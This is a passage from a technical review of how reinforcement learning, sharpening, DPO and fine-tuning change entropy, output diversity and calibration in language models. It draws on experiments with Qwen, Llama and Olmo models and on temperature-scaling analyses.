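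The theory identifies two obstacles, poor coverage and near-ties. Coverage is measured by averaging 1/π_ref(y*) over prompts, where y* is the most likely response. If y* has a probability of one in a thousand, a method that learns from the reference model's samples needs on the order of a thousand samples to find it. Near-ties affect the reinforcement learning version. If the best response is only 5% more likely than the runner-up under the reference model, the odds between them at the optimum are 1.05¹¹, or about 1.7 to 1, at β = 0.1 and about 140 to 1 at β = 0.01.

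Huang and colleagues suggest that coverage may be good in practice, because 50 samples almost always include a correct answer. But a correct answer can take a huge number of forms, while y* is one exact string. For long responses, the chance of sampling that string could be negligible even when correct answers are common. (They also analyze a weaker goal, which accepts any response with nearly the highest log-probability.)

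Most of the experiments draw up to 50 responses per prompt and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, and none use reinforcement learning. This selection beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and it beat greedy decoding for some. Correct responses also had higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones in every combination. That comparison pools different problems, and easy problems may have likelier answers, so the gain from selecting among responses to one prompt is better evidence that correct responses tend to have higher likelihoods.

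Selecting the best of N samples in this way is a mild form of sharpening. The selected response's distribution has a KL divergence from the original of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 2.9 nats for N = 50. Even so, accuracy sometimes fell as N grew, partly because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. This happened with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on grade-school math.

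In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the selected responses. Accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi3.5-Mini on competition math, but by only 2% on grade-school math. The models were trained to imitate a fixed set of good samples, so the experiment could not test what happens when training keeps increasing log-likelihood.

### Four objectives in one training setup

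Mittal and colleagues ran that experiment. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on math problems, using the same reinforcement learning code for four objectives:

- reward for a correct answer, with no KL penalty
- the starting model's log-probability as the reward, with no KL penalty
- no reward, but a KL penalty toward the starting model's distribution raised to a power γ
- reward for a correct answer, plus a KL penalty toward that same sharpened distribution

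The second objective is maximized by always producing the most likely response, which is the zero-temperature limit. The optimum of the third is exactly temperature scaling with T = 1/γ. This objective is equivalent to using log π_ref as the reward with β = 1/(γ − 1), so γ = 2 corresponds to β = 1. The fourth target is both tempered and tilted, and its exponent is γ for any β because the reference is already sharpened.

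The table shows the percentage of Math-500 problems that two of the models solved with a single sample. "Best" is the best checkpoint during training and "last" is the model after 500 steps.

| Training target | T | Qwen2.5-3B, best | Qwen2.5-3B, last | Llama-3.2-3B, best | Llama-3.2-3B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Sharpened, γ = 1.25 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 43.3 | 38.5 |
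| Sharpened, γ = 2 | 0.5 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 44.6 | 17.6 |
| Sharpened, γ = 4 | 0.25 | 63.4 | 19.8 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| Most likely response | 0 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| Correct answers | – | 66.8 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

Sharpening helped at first, but its stronger versions later destroyed the model's ability to solve problems. Training on correctness stayed stable. Results from the best checkpoints make sharpening look somewhat better than it is, because choosing those checkpoints requires problems with known answers.

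The gap between sharpening and task reward was wider on hard problems. Qwen3-4B, the third model, started at 29.5% on AIME 2024, a high-school math contest. Its best sharpened checkpoint reached 35.4%, but the last sharpened checkpoint scored only 12.0%. With task reward, the last checkpoint reached 40.9%. Power sampling, the inference-time baseline, did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on that test.

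### Why short answers win

Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to log-probability's bias toward short responses. The most likely response is often one that stops almost immediately. As Qwen3-4B collapsed, its responses got shorter and its entropy fell while the training reward kept rising, so the optimization was working but the reward was flawed.

To test this explanation, they trained models that always generated a fixed number of tokens and counted the log-probability of all of them, including any after the end marker, so that stopping early gained nothing. With the most likely string as the target, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. So length explains nearly all of the collapse. The control has a different target, though, since it sharpens a distribution over fixed-length strings instead of complete responses.

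With length removed, the results show the expected effect of a lower temperature. Over the whole run, Qwen2.5-3B's single-sample accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.0%, while its pass@16 fell from 87.5% to 79.6%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 44.5%, and its pass@16 fell from 76.3% to 72.4%.

The formula also suggests that some of the stable runs were stable only because they never reached their optimum. Suppose a model almost always writes a full solution, choosing evenly among e⁹⁰ of them. (A 300-token solution at 0.3 nats per token has 90 nats of entropy.) One time in a million, it gives a fixed short reply instead. At γ = 1.25, the full solutions have a total weight of e⁹⁰ · e^(−112.5), or e^(−22.5), while the short reply has a weight of (10⁻⁶)^1.25, or e^(−17.3). The optimum therefore gives the short reply more than 99% of the time, even at a temperature of 0.8. But a run of 500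 steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 responses to each, draws only 128,000 responses, so it would probably never sample the short reply. That could explain why Qwen2.5-3B lost so little at γ = 1.25 and 2.

The same arithmetic fits the runs that combined sharpening with task reward. Sharpening lowers the total weight of the full solutions by (γ − 1) × 90 nats, and a reward of 1 for correctness raises it by 1/β nats. At γ = 4 the reduction is 270 nats. With β = 0.01 the reward offsets only 100 of these, and Qwen2.5-3B finished at 19.4%. With β = 0.0001 the reward adds 10,000 nats, and the model finished at 65.6%. At γ = 2 the reduction is only 90 nats, so β = 0.01 is enough to offset it, and the model finished at 63.7%. The figure of 90 nats is a guess, but any value between about 35 and 100 would give the same pattern.

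Beam search, which keeps a few of the likeliest partial responses at each step, has the same objective as the run that collapsed. With four beams, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.2% on Math-500, higher than any trained version. Mittal and colleagues conclude that inference-time sharpening works because its limited search cannot fully optimize the objective.

They also conclude that the benefits of task reward go beyond sharpening. Their results support this for the models and tests they used, but the task reward drew on the correct answers to thousands of training problems, whereas the log-probability reward used only the probabilities the model already assigns.

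### Rewards from a model's current confidence

A related family of methods rewards a model for being confident. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compares three such rewards: average log-probability per token, low next-token entropy, and "self-certainty", which measures how far next-token distributions are from uniform. All three are computed from the model as it trains, whereas the special case uses a frozen reference model.

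This difference has a large effect on the optimum. If the reward is the current model's total log-probability, the objective becomes

E[log π] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (β − 1) · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref]

For β above 1, the optimum is π_ref raised to the power β/(β − 1), which is temperature scaling with T = 1 − 1/β. At β = 2, that gives a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.67 for a frozen reward. The entropy bonus disappears at β = 1 and becomes a penalty below 1, so in both cases the optimum is a single response. With a frozen reward, the optimum is a single response only if β is zero or the reference model is already deterministic.

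Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.005. Their rewards are per-token averages, and their training algorithm rescales them, so the threshold in their runs is not exactly 1. They prove separately that each of the three rewards pushes entropy down, under simplifying assumptions about the model and, for one reward, the optimizer. Policy entropy fell steadily in their experiments.

Accuracy usually rose and then fell. These are the results on MATH500, in percent, for self-certainty:

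| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The math-trained model kept improving, and so did some other combinations. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025.

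Much of the early gain came from formatting. Of 496 responses by Qwen2.5-3B, 260 had the right answer in the required format at the start, and 288 did after 20 steps. The number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289 over those steps, then fell to 235 by step 40. In other examples, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer but kept checking the answer until it ran out of space, while a somewhat more confident version stopped in time.

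This helps explain why instruction-tuned models gained little, since they already follow the format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy. They averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions, and the mixtures with higher initial entropy improved more. But those mixtures were also closer to the base model, so they probably had more formatting errors to fix.

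### Diversity among correct answers

The tied-reward test is easy to apply with verifiable rewards because every correct answer gets the same score. For any positive β, the optimum requires no narrowing beyond removing the wrong answers.

Tilting by a 0/1 reward raises the chance of success on every problem where success is possible but not certain, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. Sharpening can lower pass@k by making a wrong but likely answer even more likely. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the model has not reached the optimum. The prediction that pass@k will not fall is weaker for new problems, because the model was never rewarded on them.

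In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, training on correctness did not lower pass@16 on the main tests. It rose from 87.5% to 87.9% for Qwen2.5-3B on Math-500, and from 76.3% to 76.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-4B improved from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, although that contest has only 30 problems. These results are consistent with training that mostly made the models more reliable without removing many of their alternative solutions.

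*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that pass@32 fell during training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This common algorithm draws several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. The paper reproduces the drop in pass@32 with a small neural network. At the training difficulty, GRPO improved the pass rate at every sample size, but pass@32 fell on harder versions of the task.

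The paper attributes this to a "rank bias": GRPO reinforced already likely solutions more than rare ones. An extra reward for unlikely solutions evened out the reinforcement, raised entropy and greatly improved pass@32 on the hardest version. This fix is fairly good evidence that rank bias caused the decline in the small network. Mittal and colleagues cite *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) for a similar bias toward likely responses.

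Other work suggests that results depend on how training uses successes and failures. According to *CoRPO* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that penalizing only wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only right answers reduced diversity. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that positive examples sharpen correct reasoning patterns and negative ones encourage exploration. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns a bonus for right answers into a penalty for wrong ones, but it does not change the KL-regularized optimum.

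### Training without a KL penalty

β is zero in many of these runs, including the task-reward runs of Mittal and colleagues. The formula then no longer specifies a single distribution. Any model that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward, whether it uses one solution or a thousand, and the optimization algorithm determines which of these models training produces.

The earlier four-answer example shows how much this matters. The reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and fourth answers are correct, so they start with odds of 3 to 1. Suppose the model has a separate score z for each answer, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty. By the equation of Sinha and colleagues, the scores of the two correct answers grow at rates proportional to their probabilities:

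dz₂/dt = p₂(1 − μ) and dz₄/dt = p₄(1 − μ)

where μ is the current accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives dz₂/dz₄ = exp(z₂ − z₄), which means that exp(−z₄) − exp(−z₂) stays constant. As z₂ keeps growing, z₄ must level off. The odds between the two correct answers reach about 12 to 1 when accuracy is 90%, and about 57 to 1 when it is 99%. This narrowing occurs with perfect information and equal rewards.

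The natural policy gradient avoids this by adjusting each step for how the parameters affect the probabilities. For a model with a separate score for every answer, Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that it adds a multiple of each answer's advantage to its score, without weighting by probability. Tied answers then get equal updates, so their odds stay at 3 to 1. Each step is an exponential tilt, so a run whose step sizes add up to λ ends at exactly the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/λ, even though the objective has no KL penalty.

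This contradicts the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm. Their abstract describes the log-odds between two outcomes as changing in proportion to the difference in their rewards. This happens under the natural gradient, which would leave the log-odds between outcomes with equal rewards unchanged. Their theorem describes the ordinary gradient, which pushes the probabilities of those outcomes apart.

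The effect appears in their grid experiment, where a model moves through a grid with several equally good regions. In the two-dimensional version, the model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus. The same happened with FlowRL, which is designed to spread probability in proportion to reward, so maximizing expected reward cannot fully explain the concentration.

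### Finite samples, algorithm settings and shared parameters

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses. If a correct method has a 2% chance of appearing, a group of eight responses will miss it 85% of the time, and in those groups the update can only reinforce other methods. Over many steps, random differences in sampling can eliminate a method that is as good as the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 is an extreme case, in which most runs ended up with only one number. GRPO slows this process because when every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes.

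The settings of the algorithm can matter as much as the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. GRPO limits each update by "clipping", which stops increasing a token's probability once it has risen by a certain fraction since the responses were sampled. The paper changed this and other settings while keeping the reward the same:

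| Setting | Final entropy per token | Average accuracy (%) | Average pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Four updates, upper clipping limit raised from 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Four updates, positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Four updates, negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

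Before training, accuracy averaged 20.4% and pass@64 averaged 68.4% across five math tests, and entropy on the training prompts was about 0.37. A small change to the clipping limit made final entropy 30 times higher but changed average accuracy by only one point. No formula that depends only on the reward, the reference model and β could predict such a difference.

The average pass@64 improved in most of these runs, but with four updates per batch, pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on MATH500 and from 60.3% to 55.5% on Minerva, a set of science and math questions. If the tilt toward correct answers had carried over fully to new problems, neither score would have fallen.

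Lower entropy in these runs also went with less varied wording, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across training between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences. The paper did not measure whether the number of different solution methods also fell, but the high pass@64 scores suggest that many remained.

Another reason that trained models depart from the formula is that they use the same weights for every prompt, while the formula treats each prompt separately. If a prompt never receives a reward, its optimum is the unchanged reference distribution, but training on other prompts can still change the model's output for it. After math-only training with four updates per batch, pass@64 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.5% to 70.4%, although average accuracy rose from 22.7% to 29.8%. One would expect this pattern if training had sharpened the model's distribution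 on these unrewarded prompts.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this coupling in models that reward themselves without using correct answers. In its theory, the rate of sharpening on each individual problem is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of problems, but a change shared by all problems grows at a rate that does not depend on N. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse again. The theory's predictions underestimated collapse and were no more accurate than always predicting it.

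Sharing parameters also prevents a model from reaching the optimum on new problems. With β = 0.01, the optimum would almost always be correct on any problem that the reference model solves even occasionally. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 87.5% of Math-500 within 16 attempts. After Mittal and colleagues trained it with an ordinary KL penalty at that β, its single-sample accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.0%. Reaching the optimum on those problems would require knowing their answers, but the model had to learn general skills from other problems.

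### Testing the covariance formula

The identity for entropy derived earlier compares optima at different values of β. A related formula predicts how a single training step changes entropy. For plain gradient ascent with learning rate η, the change in the entropy of the next token is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A)

where π is a token's probability and A is its advantage. For the natural gradient, A replaces π · A. Entropy should fall when the tokens that training reinforces are already likely.

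*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* recorded the two covariances and the actual entropy changes during five training runs. The runs used one or four updates per batch, only positive or only negative advantages, and a method that adjusts the weight of positive advantages. The two covariances and the entropy changes fluctuated a lot, and the rank correlations between the covariances and the entropy changes were generally small.

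The paper suggests that the optimizer weakened the correlation. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while the runs used AdamW, which scales each parameter's update by the recent history of its gradients. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by repeating a run with a plain optimizer. The formula also assumes that every context has its own independent scores, so shared parameters could weaken the correlation too. Noise could also contribute, since one step changes entropy very little.

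As the theory implies, training on positive advantages alone reduced entropy the most, and training on negative advantages alone raised it. The formula seems to describe the direction of the entropy change under large interventions better than its size at individual steps. Its failure at single steps does not affect the identity for the optimum, which is exact and does not involve an optimizer.

### From mathematics to human preferences

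Most of these training runs used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests were in math. Some findings should carry over better than others to rewards learned from human preferences.

The collapse into short answers probably does not carry over directly to training on human ratings. It comes from rewarding total log-probability, while the evidence for typicality bias in human ratings concerns average log-probability per token, which does not favor stopping early. The sharpening from human ratings is also much weaker. The estimated γ was about 1.03 for a 200-token response at β = 0.1, while the weakest sharpening Mittal and colleagues tested was 1.25. In the example with e⁹⁰ solutions, an exponent of 1.03 puts the full solutions at a disadvantage of only 2.7 nats, which a human preference for full solutions of just 0.27 points of reward would cancel.

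Preference reward models also rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so the optimum itself may require much of the diversity loss in a model trained on preferences. Among correct math solutions, which receive equal rewards, the optimum requires no loss of diversity.

Limited samples, shared parameters and the choice of optimizer affect optimization in any model that learns from its own responses, whatever produces the reward. A KL penalty of the size usual in RLHF, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, should limit drift more than the tiny or absent penalties in most of these runs. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which avoids the sampling problem, but it can still miss its optimum because it trains a network with shared parameters.

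## Whether one temperature describes the difference between released base and aligned models

Developers rarely publish the reward model or the value of β behind a released model, so outsiders can't calculate its optimum. They can compare the final aligned model with its base model. ("Aligned" here means any model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both.) If alignment had only lowered the temperature, then for every prompt and every pair of responses,

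log [π_aligned(y₁ | x)/π_aligned(y₂ | x)] = γ · log [π_base(y₁ | x)/π_base(y₂ | x)]

with the same γ throughout. Whole responses would keep their order, and sampling from the aligned model at a sequence-level temperature of γ would give back the base model. At γ = 2.5, for example, base odds of 2 to 1 become 5.7 to 1, and T = 2.5 turns them back into 2 to 1.

Single tokens don't have to keep their order. Summing the sharpened probabilities of everything that could follow tokens v and w gives

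log-odds of v over w when sharpened = γ · (log-odds in the base model) − (γ − 1) · (H_v − H_w)

where H_v is the Rényi entropy, of order γ, of the text after v. (Rényi entropy is a relative of ordinary entropy that gives likely continuations more weight when γ is above 1.) At γ = 2, a token with half the probability of its rival overtakes it if its continuations have 1.4 nats less entropy. At γ = 1.03, the difference would have to be 24 nats. A change in the top token therefore rules out a token-level temperature, but not always a sequence-level one.

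### Recalibrating with one temperature

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Base models are often close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Aligned models tend to be overconfident, as a calibrated base model would be if its temperature were lowered.

In an early result, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The paper calls this a "quick experiment" and warns that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

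For a one-token answer, the two kinds of temperature are the same, so a correction of 2.5 would mean γ = 2.5 and a typicality weight of 1.5β. With the HelpSteer coefficient, γ would equal 2.5 at β = 0.38, which is well above the usual range.

In later tests, the best temperature depended on the task. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested several corrections on Llama-2-Chat 70B across seven tasks, including exam questions, logic puzzles and movie reviews. A fixed T of 2.5 was a strong baseline, but the best values differed widely. The only method that improved calibration on every task fitted a separate temperature for each one by matching the aligned model's answer probabilities to the base model's on five examples. A training run normally has one β, so for the formula to produce different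 temperatures, the typicality weight would have to differ between tasks.

Sometimes no finite temperature gives the best fit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also fitted a temperature to bring an aligned model's answers close to its base model's, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. When the two models preferred different answers, the fitted temperature kept rising. With two options, no positive temperature can reverse which answer the aligned model prefers, so the closest match is 50/50, which requires an infinite temperature.

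Luo and colleagues state a broader result for k options: the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the aligned model's top choice a probability below 1/k. This does not always hold when k is above 2. Suppose the base model gives four options 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%, and the aligned model gives them 50%, 45%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The top choices differ and 20% is below 1/4, but the best temperature is about 1.4, because a higher one would make the last two options too likely. A few disagreements can still make a shared temperature far too high in practice.

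Their solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this lowered the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 23.68% to 8.60% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. But they fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and discarded the questions where the models disagree, which are the ones that contradict the claim that the models differ only by a temperature.

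Good calibration is also a weaker condition than recovering the base distribution, because a temperature can correct an aligned model's average confidence even when it disagrees with the base model about many individual answers. Luo and colleagues cut GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99% using the base version of Gemma-3-12B, even though Gemma comes from another company and GPT-4o is not a sharpened copy of it.

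Many newer methods vary the temperature or add something to it. *Thermometer* (2024) estimates one for each task, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts one for each token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits it for every model and dataset, and defends this as sound practice. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps a single temperature but gives some examples more weight than others when fitting it. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a projection from the aligned model's final hidden states back to the base model's, which can make changes that no temperature could.

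Overconfidence can also spread to prompts that had no reward. He et al. trained Llama-1 7B on a toy task in which it had to pick the option matching a given word. Training on the choice of answer, by fine-tuning or DPO, also made the model overconfident on MMLU, while training only on the answer's format did not. The toy task had nothing to do with typical text, so shared parameters can produce what looks like a lower temperature without any typicality term in the reward.

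### From one token to a long response

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the difficulties of long text. The answers all have the same length, and the model sees every option before choosing. Researchers usually compute confidence from the answer letters alone, so the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect it.

A temperature fitted to the answer letters leaves out a large part of what alignment changes. He et al. split the probability of an answer into two factors, the chance that the model replies in a given format and the chance of each answer within that format. Without examples in the prompt, base models often don't begin with an answer letter, whereas aligned models usually do. The fitted temperature describes only the second factor, so it doesn't capture this difference.

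The ignored tokens matter a lot in free text. Suppose an aligned model gives one good token 99.9% of the probability and divides the remaining 0.1% evenly among 1,000 bad ones. Raising the temperature to T = 2.5 increases the bad tokens' combined probability to about 80%. A multiple-choice test would not detect this, but a 200-token response could sample a bad token at any of its 200 steps.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They describe two failures, using "valid" for a token that can lead to an acceptable response. In the first, a failure of shape calibration, a few valid tokens have most of the probability, and a long tail mixes valid tokens with invalid ones. Raising the temperature takes probability from the top tokens, but much of it goes to invalid tokens instead of rare valid ones.

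In the second, a failure of order calibration, some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Temperature can't fix this because it never changes the order of tokens at a given step. A rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens can't fix it either, since it must drop some valid tokens or admit some invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the share of valid responses a reliable sampler can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which it drops valid tokens.

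These results show limits on what temperature can recover, but they don't establish what alignment did. If an aligned model were an exactly sharpened copy of its base, raising the temperature by the right amount would restore the base model's tail exactly. Finding invalid tokens in that tail wouldn't be evidence against sharpening, because base models produce plenty of bad text too. A test of sharpening would have to compare the corrected tail with the base model's.

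### Which tokens change rank

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with its aligned version token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded the chosen token's rank in the base model's predictions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same method to compare supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on math and reasoning problems.

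| Comparison with the base model | Same top token | Ranked 2nd or 3rd | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RLHF (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tuning only (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

A token-level temperature would put 100% in the first column of numbers. For Llama-2-Chat, more than one token in five falls outside that column. Since each token affects all the later ones, the two models would soon write different responses.

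The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of a response. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the view that alignment mainly teaches style, while knowledge comes from pretraining. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports that disagreement declines as a response gets longer. *Nudging* (2024) finds more disagreement where the base model is uncertain.

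A sequence-level temperature could produce a similar pattern. Stock openings tend to lead to predictable text, so by the log-odds formula above, sharpening would favor them. It would also change fewer ranks near the end, where little text remains to influence the choice. But imitation of the fine-tuning data, which is full of assistant phrases, is a simpler explanation. Lin and colleagues found similar stylistic shifts in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

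Looking at full distributions instead of top tokens shows a similar contrast between training methods. The Qwen team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for another. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

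That sparsity doesn't rule out a lower temperature. Most tokens in a math solution are nearly certain, so sharpening barely affects them. Even when sharpening changes the probabilities noticeably, the measured difference can be small. Halving the temperature turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into 66%, 24% and 11%, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.015, and the paper's entropy analysis counts anything under 0.1 as low.

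With the less restricted method, the base model had been confident at some of the positions that changed a lot, and a token-level temperature below 1 can only increase that confidence. These few changes also mattered for accuracy, since inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gains, and the reverse substitution removed them. Training seems to have changed the model's choices at particular positions, mostly by moving probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

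### How much the probabilities concentrate

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the overall narrowing with what they call the branching factor. It is the exponential of entropy per token:

B = exp(H/N)

where N is the number of tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain at a typical step as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. They estimated it from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at T = 1 from the smallest set of tokens covering 90% of the probability at each step.

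Alignment typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and sometimes lowered it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. The size of the reduction varied widely. It reached about tenfold on prompts made of random characters and was smallest for the OLMo-2 models.

This variation in the ratios is compatible with a single γ, because the effect of a temperature depends on the distribution it starts from. If a base model chooses evenly among 12 tokens, no positive temperature changes its branching factor, but if the choice is even slightly uneven, a low enough temperature can bring the branching factor close to 1.

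Models with nearly the same branching factor can still behave differently, so entropy alone doesn't fully describe how they differ. On science and engineering questions at T = 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its instruction-tuned version 1.28, but the standard deviation of single-sample accuracy was 27.8 for the base model and 16.4 for the tuned one. Some of that gap may come from the difference in their average accuracy.

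Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mostly steers a model toward openings whose continuations are already predictable under the base model. To test this, they generated text with the Llama-3-70B base model, but took the next word from a much smaller aligned model whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. The branching factor fell, and most of the substitutions came early. This supports the idea that a few words can move a base model to a point where few continuations are likely. However, the procedure replaces words exactly where the base model's probabilities are most spread out, which could itself account for part of the drop.

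### Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, across 15 tasks. All the checkpoints come from the same base model, along three routes:

- Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
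- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and had further fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, then the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured diversity in four ways: the number of distinct word sequences, how far apart responses are in meaning, logical disagreement between responses, and an estimate of the effective number of different responses. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

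| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the net change over two rounds of fine-tuning. The first round reduced diversity by 62 points, and the second, on broader data, restored 24. The routes ended at similar levels of diversity but lost it at different stages.

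Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no β, so the KL-regularized formula doesn't cover it. Ideally, it reproduces the distribution its examples came from, however narrow. DPO is the only stage here whose optimum the formula describes, since the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. DPO accounts for 4 of the 62 points that Think lost overall and 23 of the 66 that Instruct lost. Even if typicality bias caused all of the DPO loss, it would explain only about 6% of Think's total loss and 35% of Instruct's.

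Studies of other models also find large losses of diversity at fine-tuning, though the split between fine-tuning and later training varies. When Yang and colleagues measured story writing in OLMo-2, the 7B model's branching factor fell by 42.3% at fine-tuning and 20.5% at DPO, but the 13B model's fell by 14.9% and 25.6%. In another open pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at fine-tuning, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. The predictability of OLMo-2 and Zephyr stories, discussed earlier, also changed most at fine-tuning.

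RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because these models hadn't changed much by other measures either, and a model that changes little will naturally keep most of its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The four measures also disagree in a way that a lower temperature doesn't easily explain. On creative writing, Think's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. However, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a token-level temperature of 0.6, and the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Base models can repeat themselves at low temperatures, which may have reduced the base model's score for diversity of wording.

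Removing mistakes accounts for only part of the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers. About 83% of the drop remained on instruction following, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. By the tied-reward test, a pure tilt toward correctness would leave no drop among correct responses. Something else reduced their diversity, and narrow fine-tuning data is an obvious candidate.

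Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore diversity, so the reasoning format wasn't what kept diversity low. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone can't solve the problem, but this experiment doesn't establish that because it tested only one such change. Verbalized sampling, another inference-time change, recovers some variety by using a different prompt.

### Fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity

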